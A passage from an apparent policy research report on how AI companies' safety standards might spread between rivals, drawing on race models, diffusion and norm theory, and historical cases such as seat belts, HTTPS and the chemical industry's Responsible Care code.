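Here *κ* is the advantage that a month's head start gives in the contest for the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. If there are three labs, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, then the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing lab requires a reduction about 33 times as large as the common rule does. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab considers only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The much larger second term comes from the hope of beating the other labs.

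Gan then has one lab slow down and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Catastrophe probability if one lab slows | Catastrophe probability if all three slow | Share of the full reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab is far behind, its rivals slow down a little instead of speeding up. Each rival is already more likely to win the prize, so extra speed is worth less relative to the harm a catastrophe would do. With a smaller prize, the rivals may speed up when a lab slows slightly.

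The lab that slows down finishes about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. With the figures from the first row, the model's payoff formula shows that lab losing about a fifth of its expected value, even though a catastrophe is now less likely. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles. If all three labs slowed to the same pace, each one's expected value would more than triple. This is the same pattern as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and because of it Gan expects voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to have little effect on speed.

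The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, unlike the 69 months, which is a result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research.

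Gan's labs also choose one research share and keep it throughout. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they cannot slow down in return for a rival's restraint or speed up to punish a rival that breaks a promise. So Gan's model may understate what a leader's example could achieve if the companies watched one another closely.

### Sharing discoveries to slow a race

Gan finds one way to slow the labs to the pace the common rule would set, without imposing the rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so each lab would take into account all of the danger its research added.

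This result concerns publishing research on how to make models more capable, which is different from publishing a safety standard. It also holds only if labs publish all of that research immediately. A lab that delayed publication or kept some research private would regain a reason to hurry, and foreign labs outside the arrangement could use the published findings to catch up.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines a more limited kind of sharing between two states. The leader shares older discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of the race for the most powerful technology. The paper compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

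Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. After one large payment, the laggard could race anyway. With regular payments, the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would expect this from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

The bargain also depends on how far ahead the leader is. When the everyday benefits of AI research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of winning are high, the bargain may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a lead of three or more,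 the leader prefers to stop sharing.

A leading AI company could not use an open standard to make a similar bargain with a rival. The bargain works because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard resumes racing. Once a company has published a standard for anyone to use, it can withhold only future updates. To make the bargain, the leader would have to keep some of its discoveries private and offer them only to companies that showed restraint.

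### Could free safety tools make rivals faster?

A free safety tool may remove the last obstacle to releasing a stronger model. For example, a company holding back a model because it lacks a reliable filter can release it sooner once a leader publishes one. The tool makes that model safer but may also speed up the race.

Gan's model gives some idea of how large this effect could be. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the share that goes to capability research at 50%. Instead they raise it to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tested, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Requiring labs to devote more computing power to safety has a similar effect. If every lab devotes 25% instead of 5%, the share that goes to capability research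 rises to 75%, although the probability of catastrophe still falls to about 54%.

Some of this acceleration is reasonable, because labs have less reason to wait when the danger is smaller. Even labs under the common rule go slightly faster when safety research improves.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. The two models disagree because they treat safety differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety research sets a limit below which development carries no risk, so when the limit rises faster, a firm gives up less by staying below it. In Gan's, safety knowledge reduces a danger but never quite eliminates it. Once better research has removed much of that danger, waiting another month may remove less. A tool that fully solves a problem is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a filter that catches most dangerous requests is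 closer to Gan's.

A free tool could also make restraint more damaging to the company that published it. If rivals can release stronger models sooner, a cautious company loses more ground to each of them. In the five-company example, raising *d* from 2 to 3 increases the loss for a leader practising restraint alone from 9 to 13.

These effects are hard to observe directly, because outsiders rarely know which releases a company would have delayed without a tool. They should be smallest when rivals would have released the model without any safeguard, since the tool then makes the release safer without making it happen sooner.

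## By what routes do standards and norms spread from one organisation to another?

Companies learn much of what they know about a standard's costs and returns by watching one another, and some adopt a standard mainly because their peers have. Models of adoption are usually built on the assumption that each company already knows the costs and returns. Political scientists call the influence of one country's policies on another's "diffusion", and their research offers ways to trace influence between companies too.

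In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) set out four routes: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They test these against the possibility that each government responded independently to its own circumstances. It is rarely possible to tell which happened from the numbers alone. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Countries copying one another could produce that curve, but so could countries changing separately for similar reasons.

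### Coercion and competition

In coercion, a powerful party changes a weaker party's incentives, and the weaker party then adopts a policy it would rather have resisted. The powerful party need not threaten anyone. In an example that Simmons and colleagues take from the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, the United States and Canada signed a free-trade agreement that left Mexico little choice but to open its own economy.

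To show coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted the policy, and trace how the pressure reached the adopters. If the International Monetary Fund pushed a reform, for example, the countries most dependent on its loans should have been the most likely to adopt it. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be that those most dependent on a particular government, investor or large customer adopt a safeguard before others do. A leading developer rarely has that kind of power over its rivals.

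Competition can spread a policy without anyone ordering its adoption. For example, a government cuts taxes because a neighbour's cuts are drawing investment away, even if investors are wrong about the benefits. Competition can likewise spread either safeguards or cuts to safeguards, depending on what customers, investors and staff reward.

Competition spreads a policy only if the policy affects business fairly soon and competitors can see that it does. Simmons and colleagues expect policies to spread among small competitors and among large ones, but not necessarily from a large one to a small one. If that holds for AI, Anthropic's practices might influence OpenAI and Google, which want the same researchers and business customers, but not a small developer. If competition is at work, a leader's closest competitors should respond first, and on the points where they are losing customers or recruits.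 In the same symposium, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found this pattern in investment treaties, which developing countries were much more likely to sign once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed.

### Learning and emulation

A company learns when someone else's experience changes its beliefs about what works. Economists model this as Bayesian updating, in which a person revises the probability of a claim after each new result. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that admitting outside evaluators is commercially harmless. It also thinks a company that admits them has a 90% chance of a good year if the practice is harmless, and a 50% chance if it is not. After the leader has a good year, the rival should raise its estimate that the practice is harmless from 30% to 44%. A good year at a second company that admits evaluators would raise it to 58%.

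Learning is usually imperfect. Companies that see others' decisions but not the results may follow the first few adopters and disregard what they know themselves. They may also learn selectively. Lee and Strang studied cuts to public employment in rich countries and found that governments responded to evidence that cuts had helped other economies but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Even so, if companies are learning, adoption should rise after a standard visibly succeeds and slow after it visibly fails.

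In emulation, a government adopts a policy because respected peers or experts regard it as the proper thing to do, even if nobody can tell whether it works. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Strang and Chang on international labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. The others may have signed in good faith, but they lacked the means to carry the treaties out.

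For AI, this route is the most likely to produce nominal adoption. A company emulating a leader would probably copy the form of the leader's policy, perhaps including parts that do not suit its own products, but change few of its own release decisions. Belonging to the same professional circles should predict adoption better than the policy's results do.

The routes overlap. A company that learns by studying only the most famous adopter comes close to emulation, and a dominant company's views may influence others because of its power, its prestige or both.

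### Why organisations in one field grow alike

Sociologists reached similar ideas by asking why organisations are so alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that once organisations form a recognised field, their separate efforts to change make them more alike. They call this "isomorphism" and attribute it to three processes. Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others that seem successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and expectations from one employer to the next.

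AcaWiki's summary of *The iron cage revisited* reports that consultants and staff who change employers help to spread practices between organisations, and that organisations grow more similar without necessarily becoming more efficient.

Conditions in frontier AI favour imitation because developers do not know which precautions are enough. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in early 2025, Amodei said that developers cannot formally verify a model as they can ordinary code, and that nobody truly knows what it can do until a great many people use it. A developer in that position may find it safer to copy a respected rival than to defend its own method.

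Safety norms may also spread when people move between AI companies. According to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic. When such a company and its founders' former employers adopt similar safeguards, one may have followed the other, or their staff may have shared the idea when they worked together.

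### How a norm reaches its tipping point

These routes can matter at different times in the spread of a single standard. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe this pattern for norms, which are shared standards of appropriate behaviour. A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong convictions about how others should act. One example is the Swiss banker Henry Dunant, who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped to found what became the Red Cross and to win neutral status for medical staff in war.

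If such people persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and then "cascades". More states adopt it, now mainly because they want to be legitimate, to fit in or to be well thought of. In the last stage, which Finnemore and Sikkink call internalisation, the norm becomes a habit that hardly anyone debates.

Finnemore and Sikkink's "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" estimates that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about one-third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed, and then spread to some 48 more in twenty years. Until 1930 no country had granted women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards countries did so without domestic pressure. Support for a ban on land mines grew much faster, from 60 states by May 1997 to 124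 backing the treaty that December.

The estimate comes largely from norms that spread, so it does not show that one-third is enough. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that researchers have no theory of why norms tip, and that many never do. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the suffrage campaign and still failed. Later experiments support the idea of a threshold. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had groups of volunteers settle on a convention and found that a minority could overturn it once the minority reached a critical size.

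The one-third figure is hard to apply to AI because a norm's success also depends on which actors adopt it. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the land-mine ban because they produced mines, while a state that neither made nor used them was not. For a norm against releasing dangerous models, every developer able to build such a model is critical, so adoption by three of nine companies might start a cascade without achieving the norm's purpose.

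The most powerful states do not always lead in adopting new norms. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain. The ban on land mines spread rapidly among states although the United States refused to sign it. Margarita Petrova uses the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions to argue that new norms can spread partly because great powers oppose them. These cases give some reason to doubt that a standard needs a dominant developer's support to spread.

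Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking for evidence of a norm in how those who break it justify themselves. When the United States explained why it had to keep mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, since otherwise it would have had no need to justify keeping them. Likewise, an AI company that publicly explains why it has not tested a model has accepted that others expect it to do so.

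### The Race to the Top

Amodei describes Anthropic influencing other companies by several of these routes. Publishing safety techniques makes learning easier, because other developers can reuse them. Anthropic's published risk analyses are meant to improve public oversight. Amodei attributes the rest of the pressure to "market-like forces", mainly recruitment.

Many people Anthropic hires, he writes, choose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often implicit.

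The recruitment argument is plausible, since AI specialists are scarce and a company that keeps losing them has a strong reason to ask why. But a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei is observing his competitors from outside. A better test would check whether rivals were quicker to change the practices that departing candidates mention than those they do not.

The gains from recruitment also have to outweigh what a company loses by adopting the practice. In the earlier example of restraint among five companies, if only one rival joined the leader, it would lose 7, so the recruits and customers it gained would have to be worth more than 7. Once the other three rivals had joined, gains worth more than 1 would be enough. Market pressure of this kind should therefore work well for practices that are easy to adopt, and for burdensome ones mostly when they are already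 common.

Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. A company in the lead has more influence on others' standards than one further back, which still has some, but being ahead also accelerates the field. A leader could therefore raise every rival's standards and still leave the world less safe, if the harm from bringing dangerous capabilities forward outweighed the benefit of better standards. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record over six years vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes.

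Steven Adler (2025) argues in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He accepts that competition can improve safety, because customers complain when a model proves untrustworthy and its maker hurries to fix it. But he calls getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem", and notes that even Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. He wants companies to pair the race with "lifting up the floor", because competition cannot be relied on to make the last developer adopt such practices. He also says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race is sufficient.

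Competition can make each developer more likely to follow a safeguard and still leave it unlikely that all of them will. Suppose ten developers decide independently, and competition raises each one's chance of following a safeguard from 70% to 90%. The chance that all ten follow it rises from about 3% to 35%, a large improvement that still leaves a 65% chance that at least one does not. This matters most for safeguards that are only as effective as the least careful developer, such as those against biological weapons.

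Adler's example of the untrustworthy model also suggests that competition best handles the safety problems customers notice. Customers notice when a model flatters them or gives unreliable answers, but they are much less likely to notice weak security around its trained parameters or a developer's failure to test for dangerous capabilities.

### When rivals respond to the same cause

Even if every rival matches a leader's standard, the leader's example may not be the reason. A summit, an accident, a new regulation or an outside adviser can lead them all to adopt the same standard at once. Suppose eight of ten rivals adopt a safeguard after the leader does, but six would have adopted it anyway because of a summit. Counting all eight as the leader's influence would be wrong, because its example accounts for only two.

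Researchers on diffusion often struggle to tell copying from separate responses to a shared cause. Falling transport and communication costs made it more expensive for every country to stay closed to trade, which could explain why so many opened up without copying one another. But they opened at different speeds and to different extents, and a shared cause alone does not explain those differences. Differences between rival AI companies are likewise better evidence of whether they copy one another than the overall trend is.

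| Evidence | What would suggest the leader's influence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Order of adoption | The leader's closest competitors adopt soon after it does | All were preparing for the same summit, and the leader finished first |
| Copied wording | A rival repeats the leader's own terms, thresholds or mistakes | Both worked from the same adviser's template |
| Staff moves | A rival changes its rules after hiring someone who wrote the leader's | The rival had already decided to change and hired someone to do it |
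| Stated reasons | Internal documents discuss the leader's example before the decision | The company names whichever reason makes it look best |

Frontier safety frameworks may have spread by more than one route. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to release one and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. The order of events fits his account, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, before the first company tried it that September. Features shared by the twelve policies on METR's list could therefore come from METR's advice, Anthropic's example or both.

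The same difficulty arises with embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting them, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. A rival that now admits evaluators may be responding to the government more than to Anthropic.

A shared cause does not always rule out the leader's influence. If a leader's example persuaded officials that a safeguard was practical, and the officials then asked every company to adopt it, the leader influenced its rivals through the government. Simmons and colleagues count such indirect effects as diffusion. To distinguish them from a true common cause, a researcher would need to know whether officials had the idea before the leader acted, and whether companies beyond those officials' reach also adopted the safeguard.

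## What happened when leading firms in other industries opened their safety standards?

In older industries, researchers can follow a standard for decades after a leader opened it, and compare the years before and after a law or a large customer required it. Seat belts, web encryption, a chemical industry code and an environmental management standard all spread widely, but for different reasons, and some changed what companies did much more than others.

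### Volvo's seat belt

Few carmakers fitted seat belts in the late 1950s, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. The existing belts crossed either the hips or the chest, and were uncomfortable and not very safe. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt with three anchor points that held both the hips and the chest, and in 1959 Volvo made it standard in the front seats of two models. Volvo then let other carmakers use the patented design free of charge.

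The large American manufacturers were slow to copy Volvo's three-point belt. Volvo had brought it to the United States by 1963, according to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*. From 1964 American makers fitted front belts as standard, but these were lap belts, which states such as Wisconsin had already begun to require. University Volvo's *Automotive History 101*, a dealer's history, dates the national requirement for belts in new cars to 1968. Makers could at first comply with separate lap and shoulder straps. Back seats took far longer. Germany still allowed lap belts there more than forty years after Volvo made its design free. Three-point belts became compulsory on every seat in July 2004, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA).

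Many people also did not wear the belts fitted in their cars. In 1983, fifteen years after the American rule, only about 14% of drivers in the United States wore one. Use reached about 70% by 2000, after nearly every state had made it compulsory. West Germany required people in front seats to wear belts from 1976 but did not fine them for failing to do so until August 1984, when use jumped from around 60% to more than 90%.

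Volvo deserves some credit for the spread of the three-point belt, though probably less than it claims. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* credits the company's patent waiver with saving more than a million lives. That figure includes every life the belt has saved, even though other carmakers could have paid for a licence or used a different design without the waiver. The Swedish patent office had hesitated over Bohlin's application because another three-point belt already existed. Most carmakers did not adopt the belt until the law required it, but free access made it cheaper for them to comply and may have made lawmakers more willing to require belts.

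### Encrypted web traffic

Web encryption spread faster and with less government help. HTTPS is a protocol that encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so that someone on the same network can't read or alter it. Netscape, an early browser company, devised it in the 1990s. Google promoted it, and had the advantage of running both the leading search engine and the most widely used browser, Chrome.

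To use HTTPS, a website needs a digital certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms the site's identity. Certificates used to cost money and were awkward to install. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the slow spread of encryption to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. In late 2015, a nonprofit certificate authority called Let's Encrypt removed much of the expense and difficulty by issuing free certificates automatically. By January 2017, more than 20 million of its certificates were active.

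Google also began counting HTTPS as a minor factor in its search rankings, and browsers reserved some new features for encrypted sites. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) tracked the results using Chrome and Firefox usage data, website scans and network traffic records.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 popular non-Google sites: offer HTTPS | 39% (February 2016) | 54% |
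| Same sites: use HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% |
| About a million sites: offer HTTPS | 30% (April 2016) | 40% |
| Same sites: use HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% |
| Web traffic at one point on a Japanese network | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% |

In the large sample, the number of sites that offered HTTPS was four times the number that sent visitors to it automatically, so counting every site that supported the standard would have exaggerated its effect. Measuring use is also difficult, because the share of page loads that are encrypted depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues describe two people who search on Google, which is encrypted, and then read the same nine unencrypted pages in the same order. One opens each page in a new tab and loads Google only once, so 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google after every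 page, which raises the figure to 50%.

Felt and colleagues credit the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which began supporting HTTPS for the sites they host. They credit the growth among popular sites to public demand and to the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS. They did not test these explanations against one another, and they worked for Google, Mozilla and Cisco, which were not neutral about HTTPS. The timing limits how much of the growth browser warnings can explain. Chrome and Firefox began warning people about typing passwords and card numbers into unencrypted pages only in early 2017, after most of the growth in the table, though some sites may have switched early because they expected the warnings.

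In July 2018 Google increased the pressure by having Chrome label every unencrypted page "Not secure". By Google's count, the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020. Popular sites adopted HTTPS first. A few months before the new label, Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) noted that most page visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that most websites now support it, although each site still has to opt in.

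### A gateway in place of coercion

Google had no authority over other companies' websites, but it controlled a product through which those companies reached their visitors. It could make that product work less well for sites that did not use encryption.

Suppose encryption costs a small website 100 a year and is worth only 30 to it, so the site doesn't encrypt. The site earns 3,000 a year, and 60% of its visitors use the same browser. If that browser warns them that the site is unencrypted and one in twenty of them leave, the site loses 90 a year. Encrypting is then worth 120 to the site, which is more than it costs. If free certificates cut the cost from 100 to 25, the site would encrypt even without a warning.

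Google used its Chrome browser to enforce Certificate Transparency, a protocol that its engineers published in 2013. A hacked or careless certificate authority can give an impostor a certificate for someone else's site. Under the protocol, authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request. From 2018, Chrome rejected newly issued certificates that came without proof of logging. Few website owners would buy a certificate that the most popular browser rejects, so authorities had to comply to stay in business. Chrome checks for the proof whenever it opens a site, so an authority cannot claim to follow the protocol without actually logging its certificates.

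The threat was credible because Google had acted before. In 2015 it found that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's web addresses without permission. Two years later, after further problems, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

This resembles the power that Krasner thought most important for a dominant trading country, the ability to open or close its large home market to others. Google's equivalent of that market was Chrome's users. The power also has a similar limit, because users can leave a browser that blocks too many sites for one that does not. In February 2017, that risk would have been greater for Chrome in some countries than in others. By the strictest of Felt and colleagues' measures, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted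 in the United States, compared with 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. If Chrome had shown a warning on every unencrypted page, South Koreans would have seen one on most of the pages they opened. Google therefore had good reason to wait for free certificates and milder incentives to increase encryption before it applied stronger pressure. It also helped that Mozilla was tightening Firefox in the same direction, which left annoyed users with fewer alternatives.

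### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies tried to raise one another's standards without any such gateway. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

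The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas including pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. It required companies to run programmes but did not set the results they had to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste, for instance, but chose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

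King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They took ten years of pollution reports, from 1987 to 1996, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the code in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic each one is. For every plant they then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

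where the expected figure is the norm for a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry, in that year. This prevented a large plant from looking dirty merely because it was large.

Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, as the theory of privileged groups predicts, because a company such as DuPont is hurt most when the industry's reputation is damaged. But companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

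That last result comes from models that compare members with non-members, and the two groups may differ in ways that the data do not capture. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so this second method had little data from which to estimate an effect. King and Lenox were more confident in concluding that the code had not sped up members' improvement than in concluding that it had slowed it.

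They attribute the failure to the lack of sanctions. If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company can join and benefit from the code's reputation without making the effort to follow it. The code then acts as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look more alike than they are. This is also a problem for Amodei's Race to the Top, since recruits and customers can reward a responsible practice only if they can see which companies actually follow it.

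Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry did fall by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990. However, non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members kept cutting emissions at roughly their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not signed it, which would mean it improved their conduct more than that of members.

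### Later evidence on the code

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a more negative conclusion, finding that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample of 3,278 plants fell by 4% a year from 1988 to 2001, so the increase offset more than three years of the average decline. To account for companies choosing whether to join, the study used factors that make a company more likely to join but should not affect pollution at a particular plant, such as conditions at the company's other plants.

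The code may have worked better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that it prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 participating plants, a 69% reduction. They argue that a company gains more from preventing accidents, which raise its insurance and liability costs, and can often do so cheaply through closer attention from managers. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and may bring the company nothing. The code also required chief executives to sign their companies' annual reports, and chief executives of leading firms pressed laggards at regional meetings.

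The explanation fits the idea that free-riding is worst where compliance costs more than it returns, but the estimate is fragile. Participating plants had more accidents than other plants: 1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only because the model estimates that participants would have had 4.31 without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Matching participants with similar non-participants gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

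The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005 members had to be certified by an outside body. Critics had asked for this remedy, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents.

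One likely reason is that confirming a company has a management system does not show that it pollutes less. Another is that a bad report is unlikely to change a company's behavior unless it has consequences. King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation shielded them from much competition, so sanctions may not fully explain their better record.

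Responsible Care still spread to some 60 countries. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash found in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* that a national chemical association was more likely to adopt it when associations in nearby countries had done so. That pattern is consistent with learning or peer pressure, either of which could spread the code even if it didn't reduce pollution.

### ISO 14001 and the power of customers

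ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, relies on pressure from buyers rather than peers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched it in 1996. To be certified, a company must write an environmental policy, set measurable targets, train its staff and admit outside auditors every year. By one estimate, certification costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. Like the chemical code, the standard regulates how a company manages its pollution, not how much it emits.

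No dominant company wrote ISO 14001, but General Motors, Ford and BMW required overseas suppliers to obtain certificates, and Airbus and Boeing strongly encouraged theirs to do so. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006), which covers 108 countries over seven years, found that trade encourages firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets have already adopted it. Exporting to countries where few firms hold certificates has no such effect. Trade can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, depending on the export market.

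A later study, *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), narrows the claim. Across 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, pressure from export markets led to more certificates only where corruption was high. Foreign buyers suspect that firms in such places bribe their way around environmental law, so they learn more from a certificate there than from one held by a firm in a well-governed country. The study measures the pressure on a country's exporters by multiplying the number of certified sites in each destination by that destination's share of the country's exports, then adding up the results. A country that sends 60% of its exports to a market with 10,000 certified sites and 40% to one with 1,000 scores 6,400.

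In 1997 Japan had the most sites certified to ISO 14001, with 713, and 52 of the 129 countries had none. By 2007 only three had none, and China led with 55,316. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 676,232 valid certificates worldwide, 56% of them in China. It is less certain than early studies suggest how much of this growth came from export pressure. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2023) found substantial publication bias in research on the subject, meaning that journals had favoured some results over others.

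Adopting ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, probably improves companies' conduct modestly. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) compared countries and found that the standard reduced sulphur dioxide pollution only where regulation was lax. It found no effect on water pollution. An obvious weakness of the standard's audits is that companies pay their own auditors, and anecdotal evidence suggests that auditors rarely fail their clients.

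### Cost, leverage and checking

| Standard | Main cost of compliance | Leverage over those who refused | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt | Parts in every car | Little until governments acted | Regulators, and police for wearing | Fitting largely followed laws, and wearing followed fines |
| HTTPS | Setting up a certificate, later free | Search ranking, then browser warnings | The browser | Nearly all page loads within about five years |
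| Certificate Transparency | Logging each certificate | Rejection by Chrome | The browser | Authorities had to comply to keep selling |
| Responsible Care | Management time, and equipment to cut pollution | Peer pressure | Members themselves, then outside certifiers | Wide membership, no sign of lower pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| ISO 14001 | $25,000 to over $100,000 per site | Demands from large customers | Auditors whom the company pays | Wide adoption, modest and uneven effects |

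Low cost helped standards spread, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies paid large sums to adopt ISO 14001 because customers insisted, while American carmakers passed over a free seat belt design for years. Leverage had more influence than cost on how many companies adopted a standard, as did the quality of checking on whether adoption had a practical effect. A browser directly tests what the standard requires, whereas an auditor of a management system checks processes that may or may not produce the intended result.

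Five standards are too few to prove a general rule, especially since all five spread widely enough for people to study them. Leaders have presumably opened other standards that nobody adopted, and including those would make a leader's example look less influential than it does here.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Websites do not compete with Chrome, and parts suppliers do not compete with Ford. In both cases, the company that set the terms stood between other companies and their customers. Anthropic does not stand between OpenAI or Google and their customers. Operators of app stores and cloud computing services could set terms by refusing to carry models that lack a safeguard. Google runs both, but if it refused a rival's model, the rival could reasonably suspect that Google cared more about shutting out competition than about safety. Such refusals also wouldn't stop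 people from using open-weight models, which can run without either service.

Large corporate customers are closer to the carmakers' position. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer that does not allow outside evaluators, as Ford refused to buy from suppliers without certificates. But the bank would have the most reason to demand safeguards that protect itself, such as those against leaks of its data.

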